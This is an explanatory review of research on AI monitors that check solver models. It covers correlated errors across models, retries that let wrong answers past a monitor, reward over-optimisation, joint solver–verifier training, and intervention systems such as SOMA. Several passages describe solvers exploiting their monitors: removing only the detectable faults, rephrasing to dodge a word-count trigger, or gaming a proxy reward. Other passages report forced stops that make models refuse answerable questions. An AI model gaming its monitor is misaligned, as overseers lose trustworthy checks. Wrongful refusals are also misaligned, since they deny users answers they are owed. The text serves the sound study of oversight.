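A different model is worth using as a monitor only if it catches errors that a fresh session of the solver misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared these two kinds of reviewer on the 30 pieces of work from *Cross-Context Review*, adding GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewers.

GPT-5.4 and a fresh session of Claude had similar F1 scores, with no significant difference, but they found partly different errors. Both found 41.2% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52.2% for separate sessions of the same model. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the 150 planted errors (about 85), while two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7% (about 64).

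This is the best direct evidence here for using a second model, but GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so Song can't tell whether the benefit came from using a different model or a more capable one. The study also reuses the Claude records from *Cross-Context Review*, with the same problems. The result is consistent with a benefit from being outside the training reward, but another company's model also differs in its data, architecture and ability.

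How much a different model adds depends on how often it makes the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so researchers have to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose each model answers 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, then k = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, so each model gets wrong 55% of the questions the other gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were unrelated.

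Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. They found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

Goel and colleagues also found that models judge similar models leniently. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models, using only their own knowledge to decide what was right. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges also favored models from other families that made similar mistakes, and the preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.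 A monitor from another company can therefore still be too lenient if it and the solver tend to make similar mistakes.

Later studies mostly found the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models with the same developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had several models choose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. If two judges are each 90% accurate, a correlation of 0.42 means that when one errs, the other also errs nearly half the time.

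A monitor of a different type may still miss the same errors as the solver. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, the monitor from the trigonometry run, as graders of written work. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. It is unclear from the paper whether shared training or something in the grading task caused this overlap, and some of the "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

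Models can also share failures because the evidence they are given is incomplete. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten models the same evidence about each claim, and many of them declined to give a verdict on the same claims. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the evidence was complete. If it was incomplete, replacing the monitor wouldn't help, but giving it more evidence might.

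The main opposing evidence comes from a setting closer to monitoring an agent. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges on research and coding tasks. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% in research and 20.6% in coding. In coding, GPT-5.4 was too strict and often treated optional conditions as required, while the other two sometimes missed that the agent had skipped a step.

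These overlap figures are closer to the correlation of 0.42 than they look. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors made by either model, two models that are each 90% accurate would overlap by about 5% by chance and by about 31% with a correlation of 0.42. Figures of 16–21% fall between these two values, which would mean the errors are partly shared. If the models were much less accurate, the same overlap could be close to chance.

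*Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests that pairing a leading model with an openly available one would make the monitor more independent, because models in each group shared fewer errors with the other group than with their own. But the leading models were also more accurate, so a leading solver would get a more independent but less capable monitor. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the work of another company's model and scored no higher than a fresh session of that model.

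## What happens when the solver is optimised against its monitor

A monitor's measured accuracy applies to the kind of work engineers tested it on. When the solver adjusts to the monitor's verdicts, its work changes to include more of the errors that the monitor wrongly approves. This can happen while the system runs, if the solver tries again until the monitor approves, or during training, if developers use the monitor's score as the solver's reward.

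If developers rewarded the trigonometry solver for keeping Jev's estimate of needless re-checking low, the solver could do so by stopping sooner or by inventing a doubt before each new check. Both would earn the same reward, but only stopping sooner would save work. Similarly, a solver trained to avoid triggering *Meta-R1*'s word count could drop "wait" and "but" and repeat the same reasoning in other words.

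### Retrying until the monitor approves

Take a problem that the solver can't solve, so that every answer it gives is wrong. The monitor wrongly passes 10% of bad answers, independently each time. The chance that it passes at least one within ten tries is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The monitor is as accurate on the tenth try as on the first, but ten tries give it ten chances to approve a wrong answer, and the system accepts the first one it approves.

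Retries therefore make approval less informative. Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 problems right on the first try and can't solve the other 20, and the monitor passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. With one try per problem, the monitor approves about 82 answers, of which 2 are wrong. With up to ten tries, it approves about 93, of which 13 are wrong, so the accuracy of approved answers falls from 98% to 86%. Every answer approved after the first try is wrong in this example. Real solvers do sometimes succeed on a later try, but a late approval still deserves more suspicion than an early one. To keep the chance of approving a wrong answer to an unsolvable problem at 10% over ten tries, the monitor would have to pass only about 1% of wrong answers on each try.

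SOFAI-LM gave its fast solver up to 15 attempts without risking a false approval, because an exact checker never passes a wrong colouring. If a language model that passed 10% of wrong colourings replaced the checker, the chance of it approving at least one of 15 wrong colourings would be about 79%.

Correlated errors change these figures, and the direction depends on what the errors are correlated with. If the monitor passes every wrong answer to 10% of the problems and none to the rest, the risk stays at 10% however often the solver retries. If it passes 20% of wrong answers on half the problems and none on the other half, the risk over ten tries is about 45%. Correlation between attempts lowers the overall risk, but it also means that a second check by the same monitor gives little protection on problems where it tends to pass wrong answers.

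Blind spots that the monitor shares with the solver increase the risk. If the monitor passes 30% of this solver's bad answers instead of 10%, the chance that at least one of ten bad answers gets through rises from 65% to 97%.

Feedback can also raise the risk of a false pass. A solver that reads the monitor's objections will tend to remove the faults the monitor can detect and leave the others. If the chance of a false pass starts at 10% and rises by two percentage points with each revision, the chance of at least one in ten tries is 88%, compared with 65% if it stays at 10%. Withholding the feedback isn't a simple fix, because it can also help the solver find a right answer when one is within its reach.

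### Reward over-optimisation

Unlike retrying, which leaves the solver's weights unchanged, training carries whatever got past the monitor on one problem over to the next. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard early measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer.

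Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. They called its scores "gold" and treated them as the truth. The model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, optimised a solver against a proxy, and tracked how the gold score changed.

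They optimised the solver in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the solver writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, which closely resembles retrying at run time. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the optimised solver had moved from the original one using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. With d as the square root of that divergence, and the original solver's average score set to zero, the gold score R followed

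best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how much the gold score gains from optimisation, and β determines how strongly that gain then reverses. Their values differ between the two methods.

The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think the solver was still improving. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its original value at twice that distance.

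The divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula also shows how the gold score changes with n, the number of answers sampled. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.83 when the proxy picks from 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000.

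They explain these curves in two ways. Some of the proxy's errors are random noise, so picking high scorers partly means picking answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this reduces the gain in gold score but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy could learn to favour length, and the solver could then write answers far longer than any in that data.

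Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data held up better, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons brought almost no benefit. A penalty for moving away from the original solver worked like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score available at a given distance. Increasing the solver from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the distance at which the gold score peaked. That is mildly reassuring for monitoring strong solvers, but Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes, and warn that their scaling laws may not hold for solvers that can manipulate a proxy deliberately, which their GPT-3 models were too weak to do.

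A model can over-optimise even without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a model directly on a fixed set of preference judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

### How much optimisation a monitor can support

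Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, the gain in true reward over the original solver can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread in the quality of possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given question.

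The term with K reflects the limit on how much a solver can gain while staying close to its starting point. The term with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. Even a solver that knew the exact quality of each relevant answer could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of a set of random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

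When p = 1, the ceiling stops rising once K passes about 7.6 with 1,000 comparisons, or about 14.5 with a million. More data lets developers optimise harder against a proxy, but this thousandfold increase raises the largest possible gain by only 38%.

The proof covers any way of using the comparisons, so within the model no training method can exceed the ceiling. But the model assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, whereas much of the value of real reward models comes from generalising from the answers they were trained on to similar ones. The square root of log M still fitted the experiments well. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They report that their law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

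Both studies use another reward model as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may make correlated errors, in which case these experiments would overstate how closely a proxy matches people's real preferences. The reward models in both studies scored finished answers. A monitor that scores a solver's reasoning every few hundred tokens would give it many more scores to adapt to, which could speed up over-optimisation, but neither study tested this.

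### Training the two together

If a fixed monitor is easy to exploit, developers can train it alongside the solver instead. Supporters of joint training also expect the two models to work better together, because each can adapt to the other's behaviour.

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains such a pair. A high-level agent reads the problem and writes "meta-thinking", such as a plan or instructions, and a low-level agent follows it to produce the solution. By default, the two start as separate copies of one model. Training alternates between them, updating one while the other stays frozen.

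Both agents earn a reward when the final answer matches the known correct answer, along with smaller role-specific rewards, such as one for using the right format. The high-level agent therefore does well only if its instructions lead the low-level agent to the right answer. Because the high-level agent doesn't score the low-level agent's work, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured isn't a direct threat here. The pair could still exploit a flaw in the answer checker, but mathematics problems with known answers leave little to exploit.

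Wan and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, and tested them on new problems from the same collection and on six other sets. They also trained two of the models to judge which of two answers was better. ReMA had the highest average score with every model. The comparison included a single model trained by reinforcement learning to write a plan before its solution, which is the closest equivalent built into one model. ReMA scored highest on most, but not all, of the mathematics sets that differed from the training data.

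These results are better evidence for learned planning than for monitoring. In the main experiments, the high-level agent writes all its instructions before the low-level agent starts, so it can't notice a loop or a mistake. When the agents are separate copies, ReMA also has twice as many weights to train as the single-model methods it is compared with. In a longer version, the agents take turns and the high-level agent sees the work so far, which allows monitoring. But in that version the agents share one set of weights, mainly to make training faster, and differ only in their instructions.

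Wan and colleagues also saw the agents reverse roles under some reward settings. A shared reward gives both agents credit for a right answer, whichever of them does the thinking, so nothing in it preserves the division between solver and monitor. Engineers who want a monitor to produce judgements they can read and audit would have to reward those judgements separately.

### A verifier that improves with the solver

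A mathematical proof has no final answer to look up. A solver can also reach a correct result through faulty reasoning, so checking the result isn't enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) therefore used a language model to check proofs and deliberately put that model's judgement inside the training loop.

The developers first trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs. A verifier rewarded for finding flaws may learn to invent them, so they added "meta-verification", which checks whether the reported flaws are real. They then used the verifier to train a proof generator. The generator's reward encourages it to check its own proof and fix any problems before submitting it.

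As the generator improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, and a fixed verifier would start to miss them. The developers therefore use more computation to check difficult proofs, and use the results as labels to train a better verifier without human graders. They then use the improved verifier to train the generator further, and continue alternating between the two.

Extra checking can help for the same reason that retrying hurts. Suppose a verifier notices a certain flaw in only 30% of its readings. If the readings are independent, ten of them will catch the flaw at least once with probability

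1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Combining ten readings can give a much better verdict than any single reading, and training can teach the verifier to reach that verdict in one. Each extra reading is also another chance for a false alarm, so the method depends on checking that reported flaws exist. If the verifier never notices a certain kind of flaw, more readings will not reveal it. The new labels would repeat the mistake, and the generator could keep exploiting it in every round.

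*DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results on competition mathematics, but these results alone don't show how much renewing the verifier contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with a generator trained for equally long against a frozen verifier, with human experts grading both sets of proofs.

The paper also concludes that language models can develop meaningful abilities to evaluate their own reasoning, but that significant challenges remain. The finished model both writes and verifies proofs, which fits the built-in view. But its developers trained a verifier as a distinct role, with its own reward and checks, so using a separate monitor during training is compatible with having a solver that monitors itself afterwards.

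### What independence requires

Developers can keep a monitor independent by leaving its verdicts out of the solver's reward. Training then doesn't directly reward the solver for satisfying the monitor, so the monitor is likely to still catch the kinds of errors it caught before training. However, the solver can't learn from what the monitor finds.

Optimising a solver against its monitor matters most when the monitor reads reasoning traces, because rewarding the solver for how its reasoning looks can make the trace less informative about how it reached its answer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that one guideline is to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so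 that training doesn't teach models to evade monitoring of that reasoning. OpenAI also recommends live monitoring that can alert a person and pause a run. These are recommendations for developers, and they don't show how consistently OpenAI follows them.

A monitor can influence training even when its score isn't part of the reward. If developers discard every run it flags, the solver learns only from the runs it didn't flag. If they keep adjusting the training until the alerts stop, they are also optimising against the monitor, only more slowly. Avoiding this requires limiting how developers use the monitor's output, as well as leaving its score out of the reward.

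The same applies at run time. Suppose a second monitor checks the answer that finally satisfied the first one, and it also passes 10% of bad answers, independently of the first. The risk of accepting a wrong answer to the unsolvable problem then falls from 65% to 6.5%. This works only if a rejection by the second monitor ends the attempt. If the system sends the solver back to try again, the retries also select for answers that get past the second monitor.

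The alternative is to use the monitor in training and keep renewing it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If developers divide a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

so renewal adds βd log k. With natural logarithms, going from one stage to two adds about 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds the same again, so each further gain takes twice as many stages. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances simply add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become very short. Renewal also doesn't recover what the solver loses to random noise in the scores.

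Renewing the monitor requires new information about which work is good. In Gao's calculation, that information comes from fresh human judgements of the solver's latest answers, and in *DeepSeekMath-V2* it comes from extra checking. Retraining a monitor on its own earlier verdicts would add no new information.

Developers can combine the two approaches by training against one monitor and keeping another out of the reward. If the first monitor's scores keep rising while the second's level off or fall, the solver is probably exploiting the first. But comparing the scores won't reveal this if both monitors make the same mistakes, since both scores would rise while the work got worse. Developers would still need people or exact checks to grade a sample of the solver's recent work.

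## Whether noticing a problem leads to a better result

A monitor's warning can be correct and still not improve the answer. The solver may ignore the warning, or respond by abandoning work that was going well. How often each happens depends on the solver and the kind of intervention, so a monitor's accuracy alone isn't enough to judge whether it is worth having.

### How SOMA decides when to intervene

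The trigonometry run used SOMA (System One Metacognitive Awareness), a system from October 2026. Its monitor, Jev, is a System One model, which takes a text and a question about it and returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, explain that Jev can choose among options, place a text on a scale, or give the probability that the answer to a yes/no question is yes. SOMA uses only the yes/no form.

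For each problem they wanted to catch, Qian and colleagues wrote a statement for Jev to judge, a reminder for the solver, and a text that ends the reasoning. For overthinking, they used the statement from the trigonometry run, that the solver is re-checking a finished answer without a specific concern. For unanswerable questions, the statement is that the solver has noticed missing or contradictory information but is still trying to give a definite answer. Each statement becomes false once the solver stops doing what it describes, so Jev's later probabilities show whether the reminder worked.

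The solver pauses after every 256 tokens of reasoning, or at the next line break if one comes soon after. Jev reads the question and the recent reasoning, with any reminders removed, and returns a probability *p*. The system uses it to update a running total *S*:

S ← max(0, S + ln(p / (1 − p)))

The logarithm is the log-odds of *p*. It is zero when *p* is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. Because *S* can't fall below zero, a long stretch of good work can't keep lowering it and so delay a later alarm.

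The first time *S* rises above zero, the system inserts the reminder and resets *S* to zero. If *S* then reaches a threshold *h*, the system forces the solver to stop. If *S* falls back to zero first, the episode is over, and the next rise brings a new reminder. Here is a run with invented probabilities and *h* = 1.5, the threshold in the trigonometry run:

| Pause | Probability | Log-odds | Total *S* | Action |
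|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.60 | +0.41 | 0.41 | Reminder, then *S* returns to 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | +0.85 | 0.85 | None |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.44 | None |
| 5 | 0.80 | +1.39 | 1.83 | Forced stop |

Qian and colleagues say that SOMA stops the solver only if the behaviour persists, but how much it must persist depends on *h*. For their other solver, Qwen3-8B, they set *h* to 0.25 for overthinking. At that level, the run above would have ended at the third pause, and a single probability of 0.57 after the reminder is enough to end a run.

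Adding log-odds treats each reading as separate evidence, but these readings overlap because most of what Jev reads at one pause was already there at the last. In one of the published failures, Qwen3-8B had to find another factor of a polynomial. It had already written the right one, 3x² + 4, but its reasoning kept returning to the possibility that the question was missing a list of answer options. After the reminder, Jev returned five probabilities between 0.66 and 0.72. None was high, but their log-odds added up to more than 4, so the system forced the solver to refuse a question it could answer.

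Jev's probabilities are also imperfect. Deußer and colleagues found that its yes/no probabilities were slightly too low when it answered one question at a time and far too high when it checked a text for many rare labels. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on statements whose exact probabilities he knew, and found that it answered as if it were suppressing a third option, "I don't know". *S* is therefore best treated as a score whose threshold engineers have to find by trial.

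Having Jev describe the reasoning and a fixed rule make the decision suits this kind of model. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked fourteen System One models to choose an agent's next action and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situation. In 73% of the cases where Jev chose a wrong action, it had answered all the factual questions correctly. In generated situations where the facts determined the right action, ordinary code that combined the models' factual answers chose correctly 96–100% of the time. In SOMA, though, the facts Jev reports don't determine the right action, as when the system stopped the solver at the wrong answer 81/625.

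### Setting the stopping threshold

The solver can dismiss a mistaken reminder, but it can't undo a forced stop. Qian and colleagues therefore choose *h* by counting the damage on practice questions. They compare SOMA with the same solver under the same instructions but without interventions, and count

L(h) = questions the solver gets right alone but wrong with SOMA at threshold *h*

They choose the smallest threshold that spoils the fewest answers. Suppose a threshold of 0.25 spoils three answers, thresholds of 0.5 and 1 spoil one each, and no higher threshold does better. They would choose 0.5, which does no more damage than 1 and stops the solver sooner.

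There were 200 practice questions for each of the two problems. On the overthinking questions, SOMA used the chosen threshold and stopped Qwen3-8B in 161 runs, which corrected 3 wrong answers and spoiled 1 right one. It stopped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the solver from the trigonometry run, in 70 runs, which corrected 3 answers and spoiled 2. On the set with unanswerable questions, SOMA corrected 18 of Qwen's responses and spoiled 3. For the DeepSeek model, it corrected 31 and spoiled 1.

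With counts this small, one more spoiled answer could have changed the choice of threshold. Chance also affects the counts, because the solver picks its words partly at random, so a run can end differently after a reminder even if the reminder didn't cause the difference.

The rule also does not count repairs, so it ranks a threshold that spoils one answer and fixes none above one that spoils two and fixes thirty. That is reasonable for overthinking, where the aim is to save tokens without losing accuracy, but for unanswerable questions the aim is to fix wrong answers.

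### What the interventions achieved

Qian and colleagues tested overthinking on five sets of mathematics and science questions, and abstention on two sets with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable problems. A false abstention is a refusal to answer an answerable question.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B with SOMA | DeepSeek model alone | DeepSeek model with SOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
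| Overthinking: accuracy | 91.0% | 91.3% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Overthinking: solver tokens | 4,232 | 36% fewer | 3,386 | 16% fewer |
| Abstention on unanswerable questions | 70.5% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 59.4% |
| False abstentions | 2.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 88.7% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 80.7% |

The saving on overthinking is large and average accuracy held steady, but the change in accuracy varied by benchmark. School word problems make up 62% of the questions. On the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, Qwen lost 1.4 points, or seven questions. On the 60 much harder AIME problems, Qwen got four more right and the DeepSeek model five more. Qian and colleagues present these as SOMA's largest gains, but each solver attempted each question only once, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

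On unanswerable questions, the solver often identified the problem by itself but continued anyway, as single models did. In one question, somebody cuts a 20-metre pole into "many pieces" in a way that leaves it 30% shorter, and the task is to find the length of the longest piece. Alone, the DeepSeek model wrote "Wait" 694 times and hit its limit of 32,768 tokens without answering. Under SOMA, it interpreted "many" as two after receiving the reminder. Jev's next readings were 0.87 and 0.90, and the system stopped the run with a refusal after 1,245 tokens in total.

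That refusal came from the stopping text, which for these questions states that the problem can't be answered and fills in "I don't know". Every forced stop therefore counts as an abstention, and the solver supplies only the reason. The higher abstention rate shows that Jev can usually identify when to refuse, but gives little evidence of whether the solver learned anything from being monitored.

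To separate the effects of the reminders and the stops, Qian and colleagues ran each without the other on a subset of the questions.

| Version | Qwen3-8B: tokens, overthinking | Qwen3-8B: abstention | DeepSeek model: tokens, overthinking | DeepSeek model: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 6,745 | 72% | 5,299 | 36% |
| Reminders only | −16% | 74% | −3% | 32% |
| Stops only | −22% | 89% | −11% | 61% |
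| Both | −42% | 92% | −15% | 60% |

Reminders alone barely changed abstention, while stops alone produced nearly all of the improvement. In rare cases, a reminder worked by itself. For example, the DeepSeek model had guessed the missing number in (2112 − )² / 169, but abstained after a reminder to check what information the problem gave.

Reminders seem to matter more for Qwen's overthinking, where combining them with stops saved almost twice as much as stops alone. But the version without reminders used a threshold of 6 rather than the full system's 0.25, so it required far more evidence before stopping the solver. Reminders may be useful mainly as a test, because a solver that keeps checking after being asked whether its checks are useful is more clearly stuck. Some of the saving from reminders may also come from the instructions that prepare the solver for them, which the unmonitored solver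 apparently didn't have.

The tests covered two 8-billion-parameter solvers and one proprietary monitor, Jev, which its owner can change. When Li and colleagues repeated some of their Jev requests five days later, 3.7% of its choices differed. The token counts also exclude the cost of running Jev.

Qian and colleagues got the results for every threshold from a single run per question. They let the solver continue with reminders but no stops and recorded *S* at each pause. For each threshold, they then went back to the first pause where *S* had reached it and had the solver answer from there. The shortcut is sound because the reasoning would have ended at that pause anyway, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

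### How a good detector can do harm

Take a solver that gets 80 of 100 tasks right. Its monitor flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. When the system intervenes, it repairs 30% of the flagged wrong answers and breaks 20% of the flagged right ones. The net change is

20 × 0.7 × 0.3 − 80 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4.2 − 1.6 = +2.6

so the solver now gets about 83 tasks right. Give the same monitor to a solver that gets 95 right, and the change is

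5 × 0.7 × 0.3 − 95 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.05 − 1.9 = −0.85

The monitor is as good as before, but there are fewer errors for it to repair and more good work for it to disrupt. At these rates, intervening helps only if the solver fails on more than about 8.7% of tasks.

As solvers improve, a monitor's false alarms matter more than the errors it misses. In the second case, even if the monitor caught all five wrong answers, the system would still do more harm than good, repairing 1.5 answers and breaking 1.9. Halving the false alarms instead would make the net result slightly positive.

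The same calculation applies to SOMA's abstention results. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, which is unlikely in ordinary use. With Qwen, SOMA raised correct abstention on unanswerable questions by 16.7 points and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 3.8 points. If a wrong refusal is as bad as a wrong answer, SOMA helps only when more than about 19% of questions are unanswerable. For the DeepSeek model, the threshold is about 7%.

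When the monitor stops the solver for overthinking, fewer correct answers become wrong, because the solver usually has an answer already and only has to write it down. Sending the solver back to try something else is riskier.

### A test with agents

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested that riskier kind of intervention. They trained a small critic model to predict at each step whether an agent would fail its task. When the critic predicted failure, one version of the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The other version kept the action and sent the agent a message that the action might lead to failure. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

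The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks kept out of training. The table gives the agents' success rates without the critic and the range across the four versions of the system (undoing or warning, each with and without an adjustment to the critic's probabilities). HotPotQA questions require facts from several documents, GAIA contains varied tasks for AI assistants, and ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores.

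| Tasks | Agent | Alone | With interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
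| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no version of the system beat any agent working alone. The only statistically significant gain that Vasudev and colleagues report is 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where the agents failed most of the time, so the system had few successful runs to disrupt.

They traced all the harm to runs in which the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. For example, Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf as the *Roseanne* star in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, so the agent started a search, which triggered another objection. The agent ran out of steps without giving its original answer. On HotPotQA, the share of tasks MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

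Vasudev and colleagues summarise the trade-off with the failure rate *p*, the share *r* of failures that intervention turns into successes, and the share *d* of successes that it turns into failures:

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention helps when p > d / (r + d), where *r* and *d* each combine the monitor's flagging with the solver's response. In the example with 80 right answers, *r* is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and *d* is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

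They recommend measuring these rates on about 50 tasks before using a monitor. Their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen gave a failure rate of 89%, *r* of about 12% and *d* of about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the pilot correctly predicted that intervening would help. But when *r* and *d* come from the same runs, the formula only restates how many tasks improved and how many got worse. The prediction depended on the next tasks resembling the pilot, and there is little evidence for that. At a success rate of 11%, one pass through 50 tasks contains only five or six successes from which to estimate *d*.

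Vasudev and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that the critic's accuracy is secondary. They simulated a perfect detector on HotPotQA by intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. Removing the false alarms was enough to turn the losses into gains. MiniMax gained 4.0 points instead of losing at least 25, Qwen gained 7.7, and GLM gained 4.7.

The critic also seems to have been much less accurate in live decisions than its AUROC on recorded runs suggests. In a separate comparison, Qwen scored 57% without interventions, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. The AUROC came from 1,372 examples from only 21 tasks.

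The simulation shows that even perfect detection has limited benefit when agents respond badly to correction. Always choosing the better of two finished runs would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points on the same tasks, because it doesn't interrupt the work. But the critic couldn't make that choice reliably. When only one run had succeeded, it picked that run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

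### Why the run is failing

How many failures an intervention can repair depends on why the solver is failing. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three causes in coding agents. If the task is too hard for most models, the system should stop or ask a person. If the task is within reach but the model is weak, a stronger model may help. A retry makes sense only when the model could have solved the task but this attempt went wrong.

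Suppose a model attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. It fails 5 easy tasks and 45 hard ones. A monitor that has learned only to recognise hard tasks will flag the 45 hard failures and miss the 5 easy ones. Retrying the 45 would fix 4.5 on average, the same number as retrying the 5 it missed. The monitor's AUROC would be 0.90, although it uses no information about how any particular run is going.

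Shi and Assunção tested monitors on a standard set of 500 software issues. Monitors that read the agent's work predicted failure with an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models failed the issue reached 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for the issue's difficulty and the model's general ability, reading the work did not measurably improve the predictions.

This may not hold for better monitors, since the ones tested were mostly simple word-count classifiers, plus one small language model. In a collection of repeated runs by two older Llama models, 42% of the variation in outcomes was between attempts by the same model at the same issue. Much of what goes wrong is therefore specific to the run, so retrying could fix some of these failures if a monitor could identify the runs where they occur.

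The same problem affects how researchers evaluate monitors. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. It also describes FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts unpromising runs, cutting token use by 14.6–20.4% while wrongly flagging 5% of good runs. But according to Shi and Assunção, restarting from scratch when that system's predictor triggered it raised success by only 0.2 points.

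### When to remind, stop or only record

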